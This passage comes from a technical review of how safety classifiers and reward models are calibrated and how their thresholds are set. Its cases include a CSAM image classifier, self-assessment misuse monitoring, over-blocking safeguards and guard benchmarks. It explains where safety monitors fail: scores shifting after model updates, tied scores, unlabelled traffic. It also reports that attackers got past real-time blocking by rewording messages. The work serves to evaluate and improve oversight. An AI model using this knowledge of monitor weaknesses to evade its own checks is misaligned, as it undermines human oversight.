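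Corrections for length work in a similar way. Huang and colleagues proposed one in 2025 that needs no retraining. It estimates how much the score tends to rise with length and subtracts that amount. If an extra 100 words typically add half a point, an answer 200 words longer than another loses a point relative to it. But some long answers score well because they are more complete, and a correction based on length alone lowers their scores as much as those of padded answers of the same length.

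### Rewards for sounding certain

Reward models can also make the policy badly calibrated. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench and added a statement of confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when its stated confidence was high than when it was low, even if the answer was bad. Temperature scaling wouldn't correct this error, because it doesn't change how a reward model ranks answers.

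Policies seem to learn overconfidence from reward models. On a test of common-sense questions, language models gave a wide range of confidence levels before preference training and almost only high ones afterwards. Leng and colleagues then trained a reward model to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. With this reward model, the ECE of the policy's stated confidence on a set of mathematics problems was 6.4 points lower than after standard training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. This suggests that the standard reward model was at least partly responsible for the overconfidence.

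Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each reward during training:

reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5).

Here r is the answer's score without its statement of confidence, the average is a running average of recent answers' scores, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer with a score of 3 gets a reward of 4.6 if it states a confidence of 0.9 and 1.4 if it states 0.1. For an answer with a score of −1, the same confidences give rewards of −2.6 and 0.6.

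This lowered the ECE compared with standard training, but the reward is linear in confidence, so a policy that maximised it would always state 0 or 1 instead of an honest probability. A penalty based on the Brier score would be lowest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. The running average also covers many prompts, so the policy may learn to express doubt about any topic on which the reward model gives low scores.

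It's less clear that such rewards damage the probabilities inside the policy. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for agreeing with wrong answers and for using confident language. The model's ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38), so the study doesn't show the collapse in its title. The training may have been too weak, since the model had tended to correct the wrong answers in the few replies Sahoo sampled beforehand. After a correction fitted on 200 other questions, the trained model's ECE was 0.042, lower than the original model's 0.060 after the same kind of correction.

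## Miscalibrated scores as thresholds

An operator can choose a safety classifier's threshold by weighing how bad it is to miss a harmful text against how bad it is to flag a harmless one, which requires calibrated probabilities. The operator can instead fix the share of harmless texts they are willing to flag, which requires only scores that rank texts well and traffic that stays much the same.

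### Weighing the costs

Suppose a text has a probability p of being harmful. Letting it through costs p × M on average, where M is the cost of a miss. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1.

Now suppose the classifier's logits are twice as large as they should be. A reported probability of 0.1 corresponds to a logit of −2.2, so the true logit is −1.1 and the true probability is 0.25. Texts with true probabilities between 0.1 and 0.25 go through, although flagging them would have a lower expected loss. At a true probability of 0.2, the expected loss is 1.8 false alarms for letting a text through and 0.8 for flagging it. To flag everything above a true probability of 0.1, the operator would have to set the threshold at a reported probability of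 0.012.

Overconfidence causes extra misses only when the threshold is below 0.5. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9, but the same classifier starts flagging at a true probability of 0.75, so it raises too many false alarms.

### When harm is rare

Developers often train classifiers on data that is about half harmful, while real traffic may contain very little harm. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on half-harmful data and gives a text a score of 0.99. Harmful texts are then 99 times as likely to get this score as harmless ones. If one text in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, the odds that a text with this score is harmful are 99 × (1/999), or about 0.1, a probability of 9%.

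Subtracting log 999, or 6.9, from every logit corrects the scores. To flag texts with at least a 0.1 probability of being harmful, the operator should set the threshold on the uncorrected score at 0.991. Setting it at 0.1 would stop texts whose chance of being harmful is as low as 1 in 9,000. Overconfidence widens the gap between score and probability. If the logits are also twice as large as they should be, a reported score of 0.99 means a probability of about 1%.

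This correction assumes that harmful and harmless texts each get the same spread of scores in real traffic as in training. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite established methods for detecting a change in the share of harmful cases and adjusting the outputs. But if users also attempt new kinds of harm, no single shift will fix the scores.

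### Taking scores at face value

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested what happens when an operator trusts a classifier's reported probabilities. They set a limit on the share of harmful items among those the classifier lets through. If the scores are calibrated, letting through only items with scores below 0.05 keeps this share below 5%. They tried this rule at limits from 5% to 50%, with nine models and six data sets, four on safety and two on whether a document is relevant to a query.

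The rule exceeded the limit in 42% of the 250 settings with a measurable result. When the limit was 5%, the rule exceeded it in 23 of 34 settings, and the rate in the worst setting was 78%.

Learn Then Test did much better. It takes labelled examples and tries candidate thresholds in an order fixed beforehand. For each threshold, it counts how many examples would be let through and how many of those are harmful. It accepts the threshold only if there would be at most a 10% chance of seeing so few harmful examples when the true rate of harmful examples among those let through equals the limit. It stops at the first threshold that fails this test. The thresholds it accepted exceeded the limit in 7.8% of settings.

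However, the method often accepts no threshold. At the 5% limit, it found one for only 10 of the 47 combinations of model and data set. Strict limits also require many labels. The method needs at least 45 labeled examples below the threshold to certify a 5% limit, 230 for 1% and about 2,300 for 0.1%, even if none of them is harmful.

Trusting the scores can also make a classifier too strict. Jev, a model built to output probabilities, had an ECE of only 3.4% on WildGuardMix. When at most 15% of the prompts let through could be harmful, the face-value rule let through 69% of the harmless prompts, and 3.3% of everything it let through was harmful. The certified threshold let through 97% of the harmless prompts, and 12.8% of everything it let through was harmful. The face-value rule is stricter because its threshold of 0.15 applies the limit to each prompt rather than to the average across all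 prompts let through. An operator who weighs the consequences of each decision separately might still prefer the stricter rule.

### How a low ECE can hide a bad threshold

ECE averages the error over all traffic, but a strict threshold may depend on a tiny part of it. Suppose a guard gives 9,900 prompts a score of 0.01, and 99 of them are harmful, which matches the score. It gives another 100 prompts a score of 0.99, but only 50 of them are harmful. The ECE looks excellent at 0.0049, but if the operator blocks only the second group, half of the blocked prompts are harmless.

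Messoudi and Mansar prove that, in general, the rate of harm among the items let through equals their average score plus their average calibration error. A small calibration error over all traffic can therefore become a large one among the items on one side of the threshold, up to the overall error divided by the share of items on that side.

They also tested Kev, an open model with 0.8 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning. On a set of programming questions, its ECE rose from 5.1% to 16.0%, but the chance that it scored a random relevant document above a random irrelevant one also rose, from 60% to 81%. At a 15% limit, Learn Then Test found a usable threshold for the fine-tuned version on this data set but none for the original. On the other five data sets, however, fine-tuning lowered the ECE or hardly changed it.

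### Fixing the share of false alarms

An operator can set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate without calibrated probabilities or harmful examples, by scoring a sample of harmless prompts and picking the score that only 1% of them exceed. Tripling every logit moves the threshold along with the scores, so the classifier flags the same prompts as before.

The sample has to be large, because only its highest scores determine the threshold. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold depends on the top ten or so, and the true false-positive rate will usually be somewhere between 0.5% and 1.8%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a guarantee for such thresholds. With 95% confidence, the true rate exceeds the target by no more than

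√(log 40 / (2m)),

where m is the number of harmless examples. For 1,000 examples this is 4.3 percentage points. The bound is very cautious at low rates, because it covers every possible threshold at once. The paper also notes that controlling false positives does not limit how much harm the classifier misses.

When harmful prompts are rare, most of a safety classifier's flags can be wrong even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier flags half of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million prompts, it will flag 500 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about one flag in 21 is correct.

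A false-positive budget also implies a judgment about how bad false alarms are relative to misses, even if nobody has stated it. The calibrated guard from the theory section has logits with a mean of 2 for unsafe prompts and −2 for safe ones, and a standard deviation of 2 for both. Its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is a logit of 2.65, or a score of 0.93. If half the prompts are unsafe, this threshold makes sense only if a false alarm is 14 times as bad as a miss. If one in 1,000 is unsafe, a prompt at the threshold has a 1.4% chance of being unsafe, so the same threshold implies that a miss is 70 times as bad as a false alarm.

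### Keeping a threshold after the model changes

Suppose the developer replaces that guard with a later checkpoint that ranks prompts identically but has logits twice as large. If the operator keeps the threshold at 0.93, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 4.8%, even though both checkpoints would score the same on a test of ranking.

Shire and Kim measured this kind of failure on probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal states. They trained each probe on one version of a language model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold.

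The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tested combinations of update and data set, and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probability that a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 combinations.

The scores don't have to change dramatically to cause such a jump. If harmless prompts have normally distributed scores, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 2.3 standard deviations above their mean. An update that raises all the scores by 1.3 standard deviations increases the false-positive rate to 15%. In 90% of 63 tests planned in advance, the new mean and standard deviation alone accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5.

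Correcting the threshold takes little work. Shire and Kim scored a set of harmless prompts again after the update and reset it, which brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Stored prompts are enough for this, as long as they still resemble current traffic.

A probe is more vulnerable than a guard model with its own weights, because someone else's update can change the probe's inputs. But switching guard models can also make an existing threshold unsuitable. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six small models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate varied by more than a factor of three across the models, and one model's F1 fell by 28 points at another model's threshold. The model that ranked cases best was also the worst calibrated. An operator who set its threshold to meet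 a limit on false alarms could use the model as it was, but one who calculated the threshold from the relative harm of false alarms and misses would have to recalibrate the model first.

### Scores stuck at zero and one

A false-positive budget fails if the classifier gives too many texts the same score. For example, the reasoning guard mentioned earlier had 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful texts that a guard catches, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper's own guard, ResponseGuard, judges text and images directly in a single pass. Fitting one temperature reduced its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

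Temperature scaling can't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that have the same score. Suppose a guard gives a score of 0.95 to 1,000 prompts, of which 950 are harmful, and 0.05 to another 1,000, of which 50 are harmful. The guard is perfectly calibrated on these prompts. With a threshold of 0.95, it catches 95% of the harmful prompts and flags 5% of the harmless ones. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% would require a threshold above 0.95, at which the guard would flag nothing. Temperature scaling would change all the 0.95 scores to another number, but they would still be tied, so any threshold would flag all of those prompts or none of them.

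Some ties come only from rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so logits of 8 and 14 produce the same score. An operator can avoid this by saving the difference between the verdict logits instead of the probability. That helps only if larger differences correspond to more harmful texts.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, made a similar comparison on text alone. A small guard without written reasoning and a larger one with it had almost the same F1 (82.9 and 82.1). At a false-positive rate of 1%, the small guard caught 44.8% of the harmful texts and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na points out that changing the scores without changing their order cannot affect recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so the gap reflects the reasoning guard's worse ranking of the texts rather than bad calibration.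 The guards had different base models, so the written reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

### What reasoning does to the ranking

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on safety data and compared its verdicts with and without reasoning on nine sets of prompts and answers. Reasoning improved accuracy, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, recall fell from 40.0% without reasoning to 13.8% with it.

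The reasoning version's higher accuracy came with many false alarms. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of the harmful texts and flagged 15.3% of the harmless ones. That trade-off is reasonable if the goal is accuracy, but an operator who can flag at most 1% of harmless texts can't use it.

Fine-tuning widened the gap between direct and reasoned verdicts. At the strict 1% rate, it raised recall by 8.2 points when the model answered directly and lowered it by 15.7 points when the model reasoned first. The comparison didn't vary training length, so we can't tell whether an earlier checkpoint would have avoided the drop in recall.

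Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and asked for a verdict to see where the extreme scores came from. For one harmless text, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued. The average over many false positives also rose steadily, but part of that rise comes from selection, because a harmless text counts as a false positive only if its final score is high. The plots of all scores are better evidence. They show that with reasoning, the scores of both safe and unsafe texts moved further toward the extremes, and more safe texts were among the highest scores.

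Sampling the reasoning several times and averaging the verdicts to get intermediate scores would probably break few ties. When Na took a majority vote over repeated samples, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs.

Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem either. At a false-positive rate of 1%, scores from the verdict token of the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave an average recall of 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. Confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 100 gave 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, and recall was zero on several data sets. Chegini and colleagues think this is because models use only a few round numbers. The stated and token-based scores mostly ranked the texts in a similar order, but a strict threshold depends on small differences among the highest scores.

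Two remedies did help, because they changed the order of the scores. The first was an instruction to answer "unsafe" only if at least 90% certain. With reasoning, this raised QwQ's recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, though direct answers still did better overall at the strict threshold. The second was to average the scores from reasoning and direct answers. On questions about COVID-19, where the task was to detect answers that the source text didn't support, averaging caught 79.2% of the unsupported answers, compared with 70.6% for reasoning alone and 26.6% for direct answers. This data set is an exception to the general pattern, since reasoning produced few false alarms on it. Chegini and colleagues show the benefit of averaging only for this kind of factual checking, not for safety.

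### Thresholds on new kinds of input

A threshold can also fail because the inputs change. The loss in *UniGuard* aims to make confidence carry over from prompts and answers to other formats, such as logs of an AI agent's actions. The researchers took 1,000 safety cases and rewrote each in several formats. During training, they compared the guard's confidence c in its verdict on one version with r, the average probability it gave to the correct label on other versions of the same case. The added loss is

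0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)².

The penalty is 0.008 when c is 0.95 and r is 0.70, and 0.004 when the two values are swapped, so overconfidence is penalised twice as heavily as underconfidence. But r is computed from the model's own outputs on training cases and doesn't measure how often it is right on new ones. If the model memorises every version of a case, both c and r approach 1 and the penalty approaches 0.

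On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or safety policies, the loss reduced the average ECE from 30.0% to 7.9%. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 18.5%, probably because the researchers fitted the temperature on the familiar formats.

They also tested whether a threshold would carry over. The guard decided a case by itself if its confidence reached the threshold, and otherwise deferred to a person or a stronger model. They tuned the threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of familiar cases, then used it on the three new benchmarks:

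| Benchmark | Cases decided, without the loss | Cases decided, with the loss | F1 on decided cases, without | F1 on decided cases, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 73% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 78% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 41% | 76% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

With the loss, the guard decided nearly as many cases as intended, which helps in planning the number of reviewers. The guard without the loss was more accurate on the cases it decided, partly because it decided only the easier ones. A fair comparison would have each guard decide the same share of cases.

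The PolicyGuardBench result is the least encouraging. Deferring the least confident 22% of cases raised the F1 of the guard trained with the loss by only 2.4 points, from 64.8 to 67.2. The guard's ECE was 10%, but its confidence scores were little help in separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

Half-written answers are another unfamiliar kind of input. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes running ResponseGuard after every sentence and stopping the answer once its score reaches 0.5. This interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Repeated checks give a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If an answer has ten sentences and the checks are independent, a false-positive rate of 3.3% per check would interrupt 28.5% of harmless answers. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using the highest score in each harmless answer,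 rather than the score of the finished text.

### Sending uncertain cases to a slower model

Thresholds can also select cases for further review. When ResponseGuard deferred the least confident half of its cases, the error rate on the other half was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% on all cases. The paper attributes this to good calibration, but as in Hu's review test, the gain from deferring a fixed share depends only on how the guard's confidence ranks its wrong verdicts relative to its right ones. Calibration matters if the operator instead fixes a confidence level, such as 0.9, and expects at least 90% of the verdicts above it to be right.

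*SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari et al., 2026) uses a fixed confidence threshold to screen videos. A small probe first sorts each video into one of seven categories, six harmful and one safe. If the probe's confidence is at least 0.9, its classification is final. Otherwise, a slower model takes captions of individual frames and the probe's probabilities as input, and writes out its reasoning before deciding.

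The probe's ECE on 644 validation videos was 5.4%. Raising the threshold left it with fewer cases and fewer mistakes:

| Confidence threshold | Videos decided by the probe | Accuracy on those videos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 92.6% | 87.1% |
| 0.7 | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| 0.8 | 79.5% | 91.2% |
| 0.9 | 67.4% | 94.9% |

The probe has a large calibration error just below the chosen threshold, which these figures don't show. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 adds about 78 videos. The probe's confidence on these videos was between 80% and 90%, but the table implies that it was right on only about 71% of them. An operator who relied on the low ECE to justify a threshold of 0.8 would get about twice as many mistakes on these videos as the scores suggest.

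The validation results may also be too optimistic, because Nahin and colleagues used the validation videos to decide which training examples to keep. The probe's average accuracy across categories was 82.0% on those videos but 73.1% on the test set, which consists of AI-generated videos.

Even so, on the test videos the combination matched the 76.7% average accuracy of running the slower model on everything, and took 1.76 seconds per video instead of 5.02. On the validation videos, however, accuracy was best at a threshold of 0.6, with an average time of about 0.4 seconds. Raising the threshold to 0.9 made the system about four times slower without making it more accurate. The probe was often wrong on the extra videos it passed to the slower model, but the slower model was apparently no better at them. To choose such a threshold, an operator needs to know how accurate both models are on the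 same uncertain cases.

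## What operators report about classifiers in use

Companies that run safety classifiers can test them on live traffic, which researchers rarely have. One of the most detailed public accounts describes a classifier that OpenAI released on 16 November 2026 to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. OpenAI trained and evaluated it with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that receives reports of such material. Approved organisations can use the classifier for free if they have a way to review and report flagged images.

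### Precision in tests and on live traffic

Along with the classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, which describes how a model was trained, what it is for and how it performed. The card covers offline tests and live traffic in separate sections. ROOST, whose free review software works with the classifier, notes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that the card explains why precision (the share of flags that are correct) can look very different in the two. An obvious reason is that abusive images are much rarer on most platforms than in a test set.

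OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would raise 48% fewer flags, catch about as many abusive images, and be about twice as likely to be right when it flagged an image. The last estimate follows from the other two. If the old tool flags 100 images, the new one flags 52, and both catch the same number of abusive images, precision rises by a factor of 100/52, or about 1.9. At most 52 of the flagged images can be abusive, so about half or more of the old tool's flags must have been wrong.

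Raising the old tool's threshold would also have reduced the number of flags, but the tool would probably have missed more abusive images. The new classifier therefore seems to rank images better, at least near the threshold OpenAI used. The comparison is based only on the number of flags, so it doesn't show whether the classifier is calibrated.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each reported a different quantity. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which is a measure of precision. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for banning users. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases in the drawings and animations category. This is a measure of recall, which doesn't count false alarms.

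We could use the 72% to check calibration if we knew the average score of those flags. If the average were 0.95, the classifier would look badly overconfident, and if it were 0.75, the classifier would be nearly calibrated. Even then, some of the other 28% might have been correct flags of material that was already known.

### One threshold for every group

OpenAI also reported recall by estimated age, race and sex. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlight that the classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It therefore missed images tagged as Black 2.5 to 4 times as often.

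This could be a calibration problem or a ranking problem. If scores for abusive images are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, the average score in the first group is 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations lower. If harmless images in that group also score lower by the same amount, the classifier still separates the two kinds of image well, and a lower threshold for the group would close the gap. But if harmless images score the same as in other groups, a lower threshold would catch more abuse only by raising more false alarms. An operator needs each group's false-positive rate, as well as its recall, to tell which problem it has.

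### What the scores mean

Classifier services define their scores in different ways. Hive's *CSAM Detection* gives each class a confidence between 0 and 1, and the confidences sum to 1, according to its documentation. This is not evidence that the scores are calibrated as probabilities, because dividing any set of positive numbers by their total has the same effect.

Google's Content Safety API returns a review priority for each image. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, explains that a higher priority means an image is more likely to be abusive. An operator with time for 200 reviews a day can review the 200 images with the highest priority, but the priorities alone don't show how many of the remaining images are abusive.

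Other services recommend an action, such as blocking a message or sending it to a moderator. *SITO* (2026) audits a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian). It counts a message as flagged only if the service recommends such an action, so the vendor's rule for turning scores into recommendations sets the threshold for flagging.

The audit is unusually careful with small samples. When harm is rare, it estimates precision using the lower confidence limit for recall and the upper limit for the false-positive rate. Suppose an auditor sees no false alarms on 200 harmless messages. The estimated precision is 100%, but the true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.9%. If 1% of real messages are harmful and the lower limit for recall is 80%, the cautious estimate of precision is only 30%.

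### Agreement with a stronger classifier

Anthropic has published recall figures measured against another classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses for the model to assess the conversation. The assessment includes whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

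At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two models, so they don't show how often either is right about real harm, or whether a given priority score corresponds to a given frequency of harm.

Agreement with a reference classifier can differ widely from true recall. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and the reference classifier flags 70 of them along with 30 harmless ones. If self-assessment flags 78 of the 100 flagged conversations, it has caught between 48 and 70 of the harmful ones. It may also have caught anywhere from none to all of the 30 harmful conversations that the reference missed, and the test would count those as false positives. Its true recall could therefore be anywhere from 48%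 to 100%.

A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that Anthropic trained self-assessment on examples from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then based part of the reward on matching that model's priority scores. If the reference classifier makes the same mistakes as the stronger model, copying them will improve the measured recall.

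The article also reports that recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. Larger models may be better at recognising harm, or their judgments may just be closer to the reference's. But when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell, so the model hadn't merely memorised the teacher's verdicts on familiar kinds of harm.

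Anthropic's self-assessment system groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team. It doesn't block conversations as they happen. In a test, real-time blocking reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which messages triggered a block and try other wordings.

Grouping flags by account can remove many false alarms. If each harmless conversation has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, an account with 20 conversations a day has only a 0.1% chance of getting three or more flags that day. But mistakes usually aren't independent, and a toxicologist's ordinary work might trigger false flags repeatedly. A harmless customer with 10,000 conversations would get about 100 flags, so operators have to compare the number of flags with the number of conversations.

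### False alarms on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In the launch announcement, Anthropic called the safeguards deliberately cautious and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags, so it is not a false-positive rate, and it counts each session once however many requests the session contains.

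The rate also differs widely between users, which the average doesn't show. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects reports from outside evaluators. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, saw the older model take over on about 8% of tasks in its main index, while the reported figure for Agents' Last Exam was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it measured 93.2% accuracy when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.6% when blocks counted as failures. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the questions.

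Users reported false alarms too. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* cites a public bug report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, silently switching to the fallback model. According to the article, the switch could happen on a user's first message. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions sessions that stopped mid-task. Such reports can't establish a false-positive rate, because people rarely report requests that went through normally.

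Operators' reports of false alarms aren't good evidence of miscalibration. Anthropic explains in a guide for API customers that it tuned the checks for robustness first, so harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. It also chose to block almost all biology questions at launch. Under that policy, a classifier could correctly flag a harmless question about cell division, even though the student who asked it would consider the flag a false alarm.

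In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research, but the post doesn't give recall for either version, so readers can't tell whether the new one misses more of that research.

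A diagram in the post shows the boundary between allowed and blocked requests moving, which leaves a smaller "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but still blocked. The diagram doesn't include scores. Because the labels and the model both changed, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from a narrower policy and how much from better ranking.

For its later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic also considers signals of how trustworthy an account is. This makes sense for calibration, because the same text is less likely to be harmful when it comes from a trusted account. But an outsider who sends test prompts from a new account will measure a different false-positive rate than an established customer experiences.

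### Comparing verdicts

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guards from several developers on the same 7,232 prompts. It reports each guard's F1, recall, response time, and the share of safe prompts it allows. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with the chip company NVIDIA and included several of NVIDIA's guards, but states that it did the analysis independently.

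The comparison converts every output to "safe" or "unsafe", even when a guard gives scores, so it can't measure calibration. It also tests each guard at only one threshold. A guard that catches more harm and blocks more safe prompts than another may just have a lower threshold, and could turn out better or worse if both had the same false-positive rate. Artificial Analysis advises choosing a permissive or restrictive guard according to which mistakes are worse. An operator with access to the scores could instead adjust one guard's threshold.

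The average F1 also depends on the share of unsafe prompts in each data set. About 7% of the prompts in the ToxicChat data set are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest are unsafe. A guard that catches 80% of unsafe prompts and flags 5% of safe ones would have an F1 of about 0.65 on ToxicChat and 0.86 on XSTest.

### Traffic that nobody labels

Reviewers usually see only what a classifier flags. An operator can use their verdicts to measure precision and check whether scores above the threshold are calibrated. Items below the threshold have no labels, so the operator can't measure recall or draw the lower part of a reliability diagram. A temperature fitted only to reviewed flags may be wrong for low scores.

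Comparing two classifiers on the same traffic partly avoids this. Reviewers can find out which one catches more abusive images by labeling only the images that at least one flags. OpenAI could therefore estimate that its new classifier finds as many abusive images as the old one without knowing how many both miss.

A labelled test set measures recall directly, but it needs harmful examples. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, OpenAI's came from NCMEC's past cases. Someone had already detected those images, so recall on them may be higher than on images that people and software tend to overlook.

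The remaining option is to label a random sample of traffic. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) did this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose classifier is meant to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the automated systems' decisions. The study reports an upper limit of 3/n on the share of conversations with a missed risk, which is a standard 95% limit for a sample of n cases with no misses. For 600 conversations, the limit is 0.5%.

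That limit is a share of all conversations, so if 1% of them involved such a risk, the classifier could miss half of the risky ones and still meet the limit. To show that it misses at most a tenth of them, an operator would have to label 3,000 random conversations and find no misses. The operator can learn more from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and weighting each label by the number of conversations it represents.

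Hive permanently deletes images after converting them to lists of numbers for its classifier. This avoids storing illegal material, but it also means Hive can't later label a sample of the images itself to check the classifier.

### What operators leave out

Precision, recall and the false-positive rate describe a classifier at one threshold. To choose a different threshold, a customer needs those figures at many thresholds, or a reliability diagram measured on traffic like its own. OpenAI's card has sections on training and on how the company selected the launch classifier, which is more than most developers provide, but it has no separate section on calibration. Anthropic's August post explains why and how the company retrained its biology classifier, but not how long the training took or how the company picked the final checkpoint.

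Operators also rarely publish how scores change between versions. A customer with a fixed threshold would benefit from knowing what share of the same harmless examples each version flags at that threshold. Anthropic's figure of 85% fewer fallbacks is a partial substitute, but it combines the effects of changes in the policy, the model and possibly the threshold.

Operators publish selected results. OpenAI's announcement gives one favourable result from each of three partners, and we don't know what else they measured. ROOST was also a launch partner, and Camille François of ROOST co-wrote the essay by Rodriguez and colleagues, so its praise for the card isn't independent.

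Publishing unfavourable results can also hurt the companies that do it. Rodriguez and colleagues note that companies fear criticism or liability if they reveal where their classifiers fail. OpenAI's recall of 61.3% for one group looks bad beside competitors that publish nothing, although their recall may be lower. OpenAI's results also can't show how well competitors' classifiers work. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some classifiers learn from confirmed abuse images while others combine separate models, such as one that estimates age, and that the two types miss different images. ROOST tries to make the missing information visible by including a place for a model card next to every outside classifier in its software. The fields stay empty if the developer hasn't supplied one.
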